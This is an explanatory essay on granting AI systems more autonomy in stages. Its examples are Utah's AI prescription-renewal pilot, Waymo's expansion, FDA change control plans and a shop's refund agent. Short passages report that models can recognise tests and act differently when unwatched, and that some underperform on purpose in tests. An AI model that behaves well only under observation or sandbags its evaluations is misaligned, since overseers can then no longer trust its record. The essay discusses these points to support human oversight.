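The tasks differ in every row, so a good record on renewals would be very little evidence of how well a system would handle acne, even if one company had built both systems. Acne could still be a sensible task to try. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it becomes less willing to test a use as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to undo. By that rule, a cream for mild acne compares well with many of the tablets on Doctronic's list, although diagnosing a patient sounds like a bigger step than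 renewing a prescription.

The knowledge row needs a qualification, because when Doctronic's system renews a drug, a clinician has already made the diagnosis. Nolla's system has to decide for itself whether the patient has mild acne, and therefore whether the case is within its operating limits. If it mistakes another disease for mild acne, it will also wrongly place the case within those limits, so they won't catch the error.

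Public Citizen and the Medical Licensing Board think a renewal takes more clinical judgement than Doctronic suggests, while Mello, the Stanford health law professor, points out that many prescriptions for chronic conditions change little over time. Both can be right, because a task can be easy with most patients and hard with a few. The comparison between tasks should use the hard cases, because that is where the harm is.

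The number of matching rows is a poor guide to whether success carries over, because one difference can matter more than several matches. Renewing the blood thinner apixaban involves the same kinds of inputs and the same action as renewing the blood pressure tablet amlodipine, but the worst harm from apixaban is a fatal bleed. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed a 30-day first supply of apixaban, a physician visit at about day 90, and then two physician reviews a year. It proposed no similar measures for amlodipine.

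### What 500 urgent-care visits showed about refills

Doctronic's case for prescription renewals relied on success at a different task. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) compared the company's system with clinicians in 500 consecutive urgent-care visits. Utah officials said the analysis helped inform their decision to go ahead, according to Medical Economics. The results also convinced Doctronic's founders that their system could renew prescriptions safely, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026).

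In each of the 500 visits, the patient first had a text conversation with the system, which wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician received this note, saw the patient by video, and wrote a second note. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, then compared the two notes. The top diagnoses matched in 405 visits (81%), and at least one of the system's top four diagnoses matched in 477 (95.4%). GPT-4 rated the treatment plans compatible in 496 (99.2%).

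A physician reviewed 97 pairs of notes whose top diagnoses the judge had counted as different. The physician preferred the system's note in 35 and the clinician's in 9, and couldn't decide in 17. In the other 36, the two diagnoses were really the same, as with "viral infection" and "viral pharyngitis". Counting those as matches would raise the 81% to about 88%. This is a good result for software in early 2025, and it suggests that the system could take a useful history and propose reasonable causes for common acute complaints.

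The study has large weaknesses even as evidence about urgent care. Clinicians had the system's note before they saw the patient, which may have biased them towards its conclusions. Nobody tracked what happened to the patients afterwards, so Hayat and colleagues write that the findings show "agreement, not accuracy". The reviewing physician could easily tell which note came from the system. Every author owned part of Doctronic.

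The company quotes the 99.2% figure, which is also the least reliable one. The same judge gave the paired notes an average of only 6.1 out of 10 for clinical similarity. In one published example, a 41-year-old woman had a sore throat. The system rated a virus the most likely cause and proposed amoxicillin only if a test confirmed strep. The clinician learned that the woman's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep and decided to treat the woman for it immediately. The judge called these plans compatible, which may be fair if the question is whether both were sensible. But a renewal decision determines whether the patient gets the drug, and the two plans differed on that.

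Another example is even more relevant to renewals. The system recorded that a 66-year-old woman with thrush had made no recent changes to her medication. The clinician learned that she had taken the antibiotic metronidazole the week before. Both diagnosed thrush, so the study counted a match. A matching diagnosis therefore doesn't prove that the system collected the drug history correctly, though two selected examples can't show how often it missed a recent drug.

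For renewals, the study left most of the job untested:

- **The drugs.** The commonest conditions were acute sinusitis, influenza and acute bronchitis. Doctors often treat such infections with short courses of antibiotics, which Utah keeps off Doctronic's list.
- **The decision.** In urgent care, the system had to work out what was wrong and what to start. In a renewal, it has to notice that a drug has stopped being suitable.
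- **The checks.** The visits didn't involve reading a pill bottle, matching a pharmacy record or catching a newer dose.
- **The delay.** Sinusitis usually gets better or worse within days. A blood pressure drug can harm the kidneys for months before the patient feels anything.

The patients resembled the renewal population more than the list of illnesses suggests, because 53% had at least two chronic conditions. But their median age was only 39, and the study did not assess whether their long-term drugs still suited them.

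The state later drew much the same distinction in its May memorandum on patient records. It concluded that urgent care and chronic renewal are not interchangeable, partly because a decision about a chronic drug depends on what has changed since the last visit. Another urgent-care study gives a reason to worry about that difference. UCSF CODEX's *AI shows promise in improving diagnostic and management quality* describes 461 visits at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, where a different AI system followed guidelines more consistently than physicians did. The physicians did better when symptoms had changed over time or the patient needed a physical examination. The AI and the physicians agreed in only 56.8% of visits, so a high agreement rate in urgent care may depend a good deal on the design of the study.

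When Doctronic's system began handling real renewals, the first physician disagreed with about 9% of those it recommended, compared with 0.8% for treatment plans in the urgent-care study. The two figures measure different things, and the physicians reviewing renewals may have been stricter. But the urgent-care study's 99.2% agreement rate would have been a poor predictor of the first renewal results.

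The study was a reasonable basis for trying renewals with a physician approving each one, as Utah did at first, but it would have been a poor basis for trying them with less oversight. It is better evidence for a task that Doctronic isn't yet allowed to do. Co-founder Matt Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive that he could see AI prescribing for strep throat and recurrent urinary infections before long. Treating those infections is much more like the 500 visits than renewing blood pressure tablets is.

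### Uneven results within one consultation

Recent tests of medical AI show large differences in performance even between tasks in the same consultation. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026) ran an AI doctor through 254 invented cases. The AI got the diagnosis right in 91.3% of them and the treatment right in 54.5%. In at least 94 cases, more than a third of the total, it therefore diagnosed the illness correctly but proposed a treatment that the test marked wrong.

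The test may mark treatments more strictly than diagnoses, since an illness often has several acceptable treatments. But strict marking wouldn't explain why the AI doctor beat a plain version of GPT-5 by 5 percentage points on diagnosis and by 17 on treatment. Someone who chose between the two systems by diagnosis alone would have thought they were nearly equal.

*Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), by contrast, found that an AI "co-clinician" scored lower than primary care physicians on the quality of its management plans (82% against 90%) and on listing possible diagnoses (73% against 84%). The study covered only 120 telehealth consultations, 30 for each of four groups, so gaps of that size could be partly chance. The largest gaps were in empathy, checking what the patient had understood, and taking a thorough medical history. A renewal service depends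 heavily on the history, which may be the only way to learn about a new illness.

For this reason, *TeleMedBench* (2026) reports separate scores for clinical decisions, conversation quality and software tool use, as well as a combined pass rate. A system can make a sound plan but fail to enter the order, or explain the plan well but enter the wrong order. Even a change of topic can lower a score, as happened with Weber and Taneja's advice-writing system.

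Success can still carry over, but the shop should split cancellations into parts, such as understanding the request, finding the right item and carrying out the change, and ask which of them the refunds have tested. Refunds have tested the first part fairly well, the second a little, and the third not at all.

### How a combined score hides a weak group

The same problem arises when a single task covers several kinds of case. Suppose an AI system recommends 250 renewals, and physicians disagree with four of them:

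| Drugs | Renewals | Disagreements | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure tablets | 220 | 1 | 99.5% |
| Antidepressants | 30 | 3 | 90% |
| Total | 250 | 4 | 98.4% |

The combined 98.4% would pass the 98% bar that Utah set for Legion Health. The antidepressants alone would fail it by a wide margin, but they barely affect the total because they make up only 12% of the cases.

The manager should assume that the groups really differ until more cases show otherwise. If the four disagreements had landed at random among the 250 renewals, three or more would have been antidepressants only about 0.6% of the time. The 90% agreement rate for antidepressants could still be bad luck, because it comes from only 30 renewals. The true disagreement rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

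A difference is also medically plausible. According to the state's memorandum, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder matters for a patient who takes a common type of antidepressant, and patients may not volunteer it. Kidney function matters more for several blood pressure drugs. A system can be good at asking the questions needed for one type of drug but bad at asking those needed for the other.

The combined score also depends on the mix of cases. If the share of customers who take antidepressants rises from 12% to 40%, the combined agreement rate falls from 98.4% to 95.7%, although the system hasn't changed. An organisation that widened the system's permission because of the 98.4% would have relied on a figure that was true only for its earlier mix of customers.

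Utah's change to Doctronic's agreement, from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 in each medication group, deals with much of this problem, but a group can still contain weak spots. Dividing cases into ever smaller groups eventually leaves too few in each to judge. If the shop split refunds by product, language, customer age and payment method, most groups would have only a handful of cases. The shop should choose the groups beforehand, based on where the inputs, the knowledge needed or the worst harm differ.

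### Counting part of an old record

Keeping the groups entirely separate wastes evidence. The blood pressure renewals give some evidence of how well the system reads labels, checks identities and asks about side effects, and those skills also matter for antidepressants. Statisticians therefore add cases from a larger group to a small group's data, counting each added case as a fraction of a case.

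Suppose physicians judge that one blood pressure renewal is worth a tenth of an antidepressant renewal as evidence about antidepressants. The 220 renewals then count as 22, and the one disagreement counts as 0.1. Adding the 30 antidepressant renewals and their three disagreements gives 3.1 disagreements in 52 cases, or an agreement rate of 94%. Other weights give other answers:

| Weight of a blood pressure renewal | Cases counted | Estimated agreement rate for antidepressants |
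|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 90% |
| 10% | 52 | 94% |
| 50% | 140 | 97.5% |
| 100% | 250 | 98.4% |

The bottom row is the combined score again, so using a combined score in effect treats the two kinds of renewal as interchangeable. To get the antidepressants to 98%, the weight would have to be about 71%, which would be hard to defend for drugs with such different dangers.

The weight is a judgement, and a company that wants to expand will be tempted to set it high. The company should fix the weight before it sees the results, and lower it if the groups turn out to differ, as they do here. More elaborate methods estimate the weight from the variation among many groups, but two groups are far too few for that. The company also shouldn't borrow evidence about severe errors that only one group can produce. For example, blood pressure renewals can't show whether the system notices signs of mania,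 however many it handles.

### Waymo's new cities and freeways

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has a much longer record than any of Utah's pilots. Its researchers compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimated crash rates for human drivers in the same areas of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. By September 2025 the company had passed 127 million miles and put the reduction in serious-injury crashes at about 90%. Waymo produced these figures itself, but they draw on crash reports it must file with the federal government.

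Almost all of those miles were on ordinary streets, and the six comparisons show that they don't prove the car is ready for freeways. Freeway driving is easier in some ways, with no crossings and hardly any pedestrians. But the car has to detect things much farther ahead, and the higher speed makes the worst possible harm greater. The safe response to trouble also changes, because a car can stop safely on a quiet street, but stopping in a freeway lane may cause a crash.

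Waymo began driverless freeway trips in Phoenix in January 2024 with only its employees as passengers, and opened freeways to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. Between those dates, it tested the cars on closed courses, in simulation and on public freeways. Its record on ordinary streets was presumably a good reason to start testing on freeways, but Waymo didn't substitute it for freeway testing. In new cities, the company has also generally begun with a trained person behind the wheel, then carried employees without a driver, and only later taken paying passengers.

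Expanding to a new city can expose a fault, even though it seems like a smaller change than adding freeways because the task and most of the rules stay the same. In late 2025, the school district in Austin reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about 20 times since the start of the school year. Federal regulators were already investigating a similar incident in Atlanta, and Waymo recalled its software in December. The problem didn't show up in the crash figures, because the cars hadn't hit anyone. A record that counts only injuries can look excellent while the cars repeatedly do something that could eventually kill a child.

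The crash record for one new city also builds up slowly. If human drivers there cause one serious-injury crash every four million miles, then to show from local driving alone that they do better, Waymo's cars would need to drive about 12 million miles without causing one. Waymo can't meet that standard before launch, because the cars accumulate those miles only after launch. It has to rely on data from its other cities, which is much easier to justify for a city with similar roads and weather than for the first one with heavy snow.

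Doctronic is considering a similar expansion. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company had talked to regulators in Arizona. The drugs and questions could stay the same there, so Utah's results would be highly relevant, but the patients, pharmacies and physicians who take over escalated cases would be different.

### Less review is a new condition

Even if the shop never adds a task, removing the employee changes the conditions under which the agent built its record. Customers may learn that no employee checks claims under $50, and more of them will then probably claim $45 for a mug that isn't broken. The old record contains few such claims because an employee used to read them all.

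The agent may also behave differently. Some language models can recognise when they are being tested, and they sometimes mention it in their written reasoning. Developers have reported this in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models, and were still doing so in 2026. Recognising a test has at least some effect on behaviour. In its 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model misbehaved somewhat more often when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test.

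A refund agent's good record under obvious supervision is weaker evidence about its unsupervised work than the same record would be for a simple program that can't tell whether it is being supervised. But the evidence doesn't show that the agent behaves well only while an employee is watching. Most of it comes from artificial tests of serious misconduct, and most wrong refunds are misreadings rather than misconduct.

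The shop can check this with fairly little extra work. For some weeks, it could run two versions of the task, one unchanged and one with every sign of review removed from what the agent sees, such as a prompt that mentions "a draft for approval". It should assign cases to the two versions at random, and an employee should still check every refund before any money moves. If the agent makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases when it can see that a person will check, and 35 in 1,000 when it can't, the gap is just large enough to be unlikely to come from chance. Detecting a smaller gap would take more cases. The test could also miss the effect if the model infers supervision from something the shop forgot to remove.

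### When small steps add up

Even when each extension of autonomy closely resembles the one before, the last can have little in common with the first. This has long happened with medical devices in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many devices because they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which it may have cleared in the same way. The maker often doesn't have to run a clinical trial.

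The best-known failure is the ASR XL, a metal hip that DePuy recalled in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation. In 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the series of comparisons with older devices that led to it. The series included 95 devices over more than five decades, some of them metal hips that surgeons had abandoned because they failed so often. Each time, someone had judged the new device close enough to an older one, and nobody had to show that the ASR XL itself worked well in patients.

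Makers of AI devices use the same route. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger found in 2023 that more than a third of the cleared AI devices they examined descended directly from a device with no AI. Lee and colleagues looked at 950 AI devices in 2025 and found that companies had recalled 60 of them, some more than once. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, and recalls were more common where the maker had reported no clinical validation. These figures suggest that resemblance is a poor replacement for trying the device on patients. They don't show that clearance by resemblance usually fails, because a recall can concern a minor fault and most of the 950 devices were not recalled.

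Mello's warning about scope creep in Utah concerns the same process within one product. TechTarget summarises it as the risk that, once people have accepted an AI system, its vendor can change it substantially without the scrutiny it received when it was first adopted. Mello wrote that if the pilot leads to wider use, someone should be firmly in control when that happens.

Doctronic's stated hopes show how the steps might go. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company would like to add injectables, including the GLP-1 drugs used for diabetes and weight loss, once it has proved the system safe. The company could argue that the system already renews diabetes tablets. But clinicians usually raise the dose of a GLP-1 drug in stages, so a patient who asks for a renewal may need a different dose, which the system isn't allowed to choose. Dose changes might come next, and then first prescriptions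 for strep throat. A regulator who compared each request only with the previous one could approve them all, and end up with something close to an AI general practice that nobody had assessed as one.

Some harm also builds up even when the AI is given no new permissions. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that physicians use expiring prescriptions to get patients into the clinic, where they can check for other problems. Skipping one visit rarely matters, but skipping them for several years might, and reviewers who judge renewals one by one would never see the harm. Utah's limit on the number of refills before a visit is a sensible defence while it remains in place.

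These examples don't prove that expansion in steps is unsound. Comparing each version with the one before it goes wrong when each step allows a small decline and nobody checks against the original. Suppose the shop approves any change that raises the agent's error rate by no more than half a percentage point. Starting from 2%, six approved changes could take it to 5%. If the shop instead requires every version to stay within half a point of the original 2%, the limit stays at 2.5% no matter how many changes it approves.

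When the agent takes on a new task such as cancellations, the shop should compare it with how well employees did that task before, not with the agent's refund error rate, because a wrong cancellation and a wrong refund do different damage. The shop should also add up the harm from everything the agent is allowed to do. If refund mistakes cost $120 a week and each of four new tasks adds $150, no single addition looks alarming, but the total is $720 a week, six times the starting figure. That may still be worthwhile if the agent saves thousands of dollars in wages. The manager should weigh the full $720 against those savings instead of judging each $150 increase separately.

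The shop can compare the agent with the employees' baseline only if it recorded that baseline before the agent started. Once the agent has handled cancellations for a year, the employees who used to do them may have left or fallen out of practice, and nobody can then measure how good they were. Tracking the outcomes of a few hundred employee-handled cancellations for two months would be enough to measure common errors.

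## Approving the next step

Suppose the refund agent has a good record, and the head of customer service wants to stop approving its smallest refunds. Someone has to accept or refuse the proposal, and the shop should still be able to explain that decision a year later. A one-page record is enough if someone writes most of it before the results come in.

### The approval record

The proposer first writes down the change, the expected gain and the result that would justify the change. The shop then collects the evidence, and someone other than the proposer checks whether it meets that threshold. If it does, that person approves the change for a limited period and the shop updates its register of permissions.

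| Entry | The refund agent |
|---|---|
| Proposed change | Refunds of up to $20 go out without an employee's approval. About 300 of the 1,000 weekly requests qualify. |
| Expected gain | About $75 a week, after extra losses and checks |
| Threshold, fixed on 4 January 2027 | In the next 1,000 such requests, at most 28 wrong drafts and none to the wrong account |
| Evidence, complete on 29 March | 19 wrong drafts, none to the wrong account; complaints and card disputes followed for 60 days |
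| Rollout | 5 April to 2 May: a random fifth of these refunds, with every one checked the next day. From 3 May: all of them, if the approver signs again, with 100 checked a week |
| Controls that stay | The limit on refunds per order, the handover rules and the log; the payment system also holds unapproved refunds to $20 each and $800 a day |
| Rollback condition | Any refund to the wrong account, ten wrong refunds in the first four weeks, or seven in any later week's 100 checks. Every refund then needs approval again. |
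| Proposer | Head of customer service |
| Approver | Finance director |
| Expiry | 30 September 2027, or any new model or prompt |

The shop based the limit of 28 on the error rate it is willing to accept. Two employees decide each of the 1,000 requests separately, because one employee misses about a fifth of the agent's errors. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss about 4% of the errors. An agent that is wrong 4% of the time would then pass about once in 20 attempts, while one that is wrong 2% of the time would nearly always pass.

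Setting the threshold on 4 January prevents a common argument in March about whether the agent passed. If the agent had made 31 wrong drafts and there were no written threshold, the head of customer service could have found four that were debatable and argued for approval. With the threshold already written down, the approver would refuse. The shop could try again with new cases, but it should keep the refusal on file so that the next approver knows this is a second attempt.

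Dropping approval saves ten hours a week, but the 100 checks take a little over three. At $20 an hour, the net saving is about $133 a week. However, the agent gets about six of these 300 refunds wrong each week, and the employee currently stops all but about one. Without approval, the additional errors would cost about $58 a week, at an average of $12 each, reducing the saving to $75. The second employee's 33 hours of checking cost about $667, so the test takes about nine weeks to pay for itself.

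A shop might reasonably drop the idea at $75, and it's better to learn the cost in January than in March. Tomašev and colleagues argue more generally that in high-consequence work, the cost of monitoring and assurance can make a person cheaper than an agent.

### From silent running to wider use

A new task should pass through four stages, each of which can expose faults that the stage before it could not.

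In **silent running**, the agent receives a copy of each live request and records what it would have done, while employees work as usual without seeing its answer. If the shop did this with cancellations for four weeks, it would have about 200 cases to compare. Suppose the agent and the employees differ on 24, and a third person who reviews those finds the agent wrong in 14, the employee wrong in six, and both answers acceptable in four. The known error rate is then 7% for the agent and 3% for the employees, and none of the agent's errors has affected a customer.

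Silent running can't show how customers respond to the agent, because customers are replying to the employee. The agent also never touches the order system, so a faulty connection that cancels an order twice would go unnoticed. And if the agent and the employee make the same mistake, nobody reads the case.

In the **review before action** stage, the agent prepares real cancellations and a person approves each one. This tests the connection and the agent's own conversations with customers. The refund agent has been at this stage since launch.

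Software engineers call a trial on a small share of live cases a canary release. The shop lets a random fifth of the small refunds go out without approval, which is 60 a week or 240 in four weeks. It should expect about five wrong ones, costing about $60, and ten would suggest that something has changed. The selection has to be random because a manager who picks the cases will tend to pick easy ones, and the result won't apply to the rest.

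Rare faults may not show up in a trial but can appear in wider use. A fault that affects one refund in 2,000 has an 11% chance of occurring in a trial of 240 refunds, but at 300 refunds a week it would occur about eight times a year. The limits and checks therefore have to stay in place after a successful trial.

Zheng and colleagues designed their oil-field assistant so that individual workflows, rather than the whole system, can advance from giving advice to acting under supervision once reliable automatic checks exist for a bounded and reversible part of the job. Their drilling-data system can also move down from supervised action to advice and back up without the company having to grade its capability again each time. An organisation will probably be more willing to return a system to advice if doing so is easy.

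### Why to change one thing at a time

Replacing the model on the day the shop drops approval is the combination of changes most worth forbidding. The 1,000 cases in the record come from one model, with one prompt and one set of limits. They are evidence only about the old agent, and the person who would have noticed the new one's mistakes is no longer checking its work.

Approving changes one at a time is slow. The refund proposal takes about 17 weeks from setting the threshold to the end of the small-share trial. If the shop also wanted a higher cap, a new model and cancellations, doing all four changes in sequence would take well over a year. Competitors won't wait that long, and the employees doing the reviews may leave before the last one is finished.

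The shop can recover some of that time. Changes to unrelated tasks can run side by side as long as the log keeps them apart, so a trial with refunds needn't hold up one with address changes. It can also test two changes together by assigning requests at random to four groups while employees still approve everything:

| 1,000 requests | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 250 | 250 |
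| New model | 250 | 250 |

Comparing the rows shows the effect of the model, and comparing the columns shows the effect of the prompt. Each comparison uses all 1,000 cases, 500 against 500. A rise in errors from 2% to 5% would probably show, but a rise to 3% could easily be mistaken for chance. The table can also show whether the new prompt works only with the new model, which separate trials might miss.

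Security fixes are an exception, because leaving a known vulnerability open for four months is worse than making the evidence harder to interpret. The shop can install the fix at once and go back to approving every refund until it has checked a few hundred cases.

### Evidence or the calendar

Plans for introducing an agent often follow a timetable, with full review in the first month, sampling in the second and independent operation in the third. This helps managers arrange staff, but it reduces review on schedule whether or not the agent's work justifies it. By the time a change is due, the reviewers may have moved to other jobs, and a manager who wants to keep full review has to ask for them back.

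Doctronic's system was still in phase one after seven months, much longer than under a typical timetable. The state published no number for Doctronic, so outsiders can't tell whether the delay was due to caution or slow business.

Evidence alone is also not enough, because nobody has to look at it. An agent could make no serious errors for two years while an employee goes on approving every refund out of habit. The shop should therefore set a date for each decision and base the decision on the evidence. The refunds row in the shop's register expires on 31 March, so the shop has to decide that week. If the evidence is missing, the permission stays as it is or lapses.

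Time also matters because some harm appears late. The shop can collect 1,000 small refunds in a little over three weeks, but card disputes arrive for up to 60 days, so the record is held until 29 March. For a blood pressure tablet, the wait would have to last months. A minimum number of cases alone, such as Utah's original 250 patients, doesn't ensure that wait.

### Who decides

The agent should never widen its own permission, however well it has performed. An agent's claim that it is ready is poor evidence because, as Tomašev and colleagues note, current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. They also cite experiments in which leading models deliberately underperformed or adjusted their behaviour in tests. An AI system can gather the figures and draft the record, but a person has to sign it and change the permission setting.

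The team that runs the agent is a better judge than the agent, but it has an interest in the outcome. The head of customer service saves staff hours if the proposal passes, while finance bears the losses from wrong refunds. A vendor paid per case handled has an even more obvious interest. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which someone acting for another has different motives and may hold back information. In Utah, Doctronic's own physicians judged Doctronic's renewals, and even honest people may be lenient on borderline cases when their employer's product is at stake.

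The proposer should therefore supply the evidence and someone else should decide. Zheng and colleagues describe this arrangement at ExxonMobil, where AI projects go through an intake process with risk questionnaires, trained risk advisers and a project-tracking dashboard. The company had run this system for two years before adding autonomy levels. A small shop can't copy that, but the owner can at least sign the approval instead of the manager who made the proposal.

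The approver needs enough standing to refuse. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation, where large differences in rank or experience have caused errors by stopping people from speaking up. A junior analyst who has to approve the chief executive's favourite project can't easily refuse, so the approval isn't an independent check.

Separation has drawbacks, because the finance director knows less about complaints than the head of customer service and may also refuse too often, since people get blamed much more for approving a bad proposal than for failing to approve a good one. Requiring a written reason and a reply within, say, two weeks makes lazy refusals harder. Showing the approver what each month of delay costs, about $325 for this proposal, would also help.

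### Changes the FDA approves in advance

In some fields, the law requires a regulator's approval before an organisation changes the system. In the United States, the maker of a medical device must generally file a new submission with the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A maker that often retrains its AI software could therefore have to file many submissions.

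Congress created a way round this, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes when it first applies, and the FDA authorises the device and the plan together. The current recommendations for AI are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. The plan has three parts:

- A description of each planned change, including whether the maker or the software itself will install it.
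- A protocol for each change, covering data, retraining, testing and installation, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together.

Agency officials explained how to use a plan in a webinar on the previous version, the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025). The maker asks whether the plan describes the change, and then whether the maker has followed the protocol and met its criteria. If both answers are yes, the maker can make the change and file the analysis in its own records. Otherwise, the ordinary rules apply and usually require a new submission.

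The officials gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan lets the maker speed up detection as long as accuracy stays above a set level. Retraining makes the system 20% faster with statistically equivalent accuracy, so the maker can release the new version. The maker then wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug. That may be a sensible next step, but it isn't in the plan and could affect safety, so it needs a new submission.

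Every change in the plan must keep the device within its existing intended use, and generally within its indications, meaning the conditions and patients it is for. A maker might still add a compatible scanner, or retrain the model on more data about a particular group of the patients already covered so that it can support use in that group. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says that a plan is not "blanket permission" for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

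This makes the plans much better suited to improving software's capabilities than to giving it more autonomy. A maker could use a plan to improve software that advises a physician. Letting the same software act without the physician would probably change its intended use, so the maker would have to apply again.

They do guard against small changes adding up, as happened with DePuy's metal hip. The maker has to compare each changed version with the device as it was before any of the changes, and consider the combined effect of those changes. If another company later seeks clearance on the grounds that its product resembles the device, it too must compare its product with the version from before the changes. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission.

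*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* reports an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The updated version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on patients whose data the developers had not used for training. It also had to perform no worse than the previous version, within a set margin, in each subgroup. A shop could use both tests for a new version of its agent.

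### California's permits for driverless cars

California requires a new permit for each increase in a car's autonomy. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the rules that the Department of Motor Vehicles adopted on 28 April 2026. A manufacturer first tests with a safety driver in the car, then without one, and only then applies to deploy the cars commercially. It must log 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy trucks.

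California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a maker's application to show test miles across the whole range of conditions in which it intends to operate. The maker must also report crashes, sudden braking and, for the most autonomous cars, any that got stuck in the previous 12 months. It must submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the cars are safe. The safety case covers hardware faults, the AI, cybersecurity and daily operations. The maker must also certify that the cars can't drive themselves outside the conditions it has named.

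To change a permit's operating parameters, the maker needs an amendment, which requires an updated safety case and at least 25,000 more test miles. This is half the original distance, so the state gives the earlier record some credit but doesn't treat it as enough. Slow vehicles need 10,000 miles for the permit and another 10,000 for the amendment. A truck maker needs 250,000 more miles for an amendment and can drive up to 200,000 of them outside California if it reports them fully.

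Meeting the mileage requirements is weak evidence of safety on its own. Fatal crashes are so rare that a car could be many times more dangerous than a human driver and still finish 50,000 miles without killing anyone. The miles mostly show that the car has met ordinary conditions, so the maker has to make the argument about rare crashes in its safety case. The maker also certifies that its own cars are safe, but the DMV decides whether to approve the next step and may consult outside experts.

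The new rules also let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, or where, how fast or in what weather its vehicles drive. Regulators who can only suspend a permit, as the DMV did with Cruise in 2023, may hesitate to act on a moderate problem. A shop could also restrict its AI only in part, for example by returning evening refunds to full review if errors cluster in the evening.

### The EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or control safety in regulated products. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" to the system requires a new assessment.

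A modification is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the intended purpose. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies, including its context and conditions. If the instructions for a hiring system tell a recruiter to confirm every rejection, removing the recruiter would probably count as a change of purpose, even if the software stays the same. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider set out in the first assessment are not substantial. This resembles the FDA's plans, but for most stand-alone uses on the high-risk list, the European provider approves its own plan, because it makes the assessment without an outside body.

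High-risk systems must also record events automatically, including those that help identify a substantial modification. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it, and the organisation using it must assign trained people with the authority to do so. The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so a company can comply by having people review actions afterwards if the system's design and instructions support this.

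Most of these duties don't apply yet because the EU postponed them in its Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A company that introduces a hiring agent today would still be wise to start keeping the records.

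The refund agent isn't on the high-risk list, but a small extension could put it there. If the shop let the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent would be judging creditworthiness, which is a high-risk use. A company that repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. The manager may see the change as one more customer-service task, so the approval form should include a question about whether a different law applies to the new task.

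### Singapore's voluntary framework

IMDA's framework for agentic AI recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks at the start, make particular people accountable, test and monitor the agent, and tell users what they are responsible for. The framework is voluntary, but Singapore's laws still apply to what a company's agents do.

It is more concrete about rollout than the European law. It suggests first giving the agent to trained or experienced users, with restricted tools and access only to lower-risk systems. It also recommends that organisations choose when a person must approve the agent's actions, such as before an irreversible one. The company decides what result would justify the next step and whether that result has been reached, so the process depends on the company's honesty.

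| Rules | What can change without fresh approval | What needs fresh approval | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plans | Changes in the authorised plan that meet its criteria | A new intended use; most changes to the plan | The FDA |
| California's permits | Operation within the permit's stated conditions | Each move from safety driver to driverless testing to deployment; changed operating parameters | The DMV |
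| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Changes that don't affect compliance or purpose; for learning systems, those set out beforehand | A substantial modification | Often the provider; an outside body for some systems |
| Singapore's framework | Anything lawful | Nothing under the framework itself | The organisation |

Under the first three, a change of purpose or operating conditions is a reason to reassess. An organization with no regulator can adopt the same rule at no cost.

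### Do formal gates slow useful systems?

Every approval gate delays good changes along with bad ones. If an update would catch more cancers, six months of paperwork harms the patients whose cancers are missed in that time, although nobody will be able to identify them. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that without well-designed change plans, regulation could become a bottleneck as surgical AI keeps improving. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) also warns of delayed access for patients and less investment. The Chamber represents companies that would gain from lighter rules, but it concedes that a framework can be badly calibrated "in either direction".

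Regulators can approve a series of changes at once, so the maker doesn't have to come back each time. The FDA does this through predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), but few makers have used them. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had a plan. Dabek and colleagues call this a missed opportunity and write that the barriers remain unidentified.

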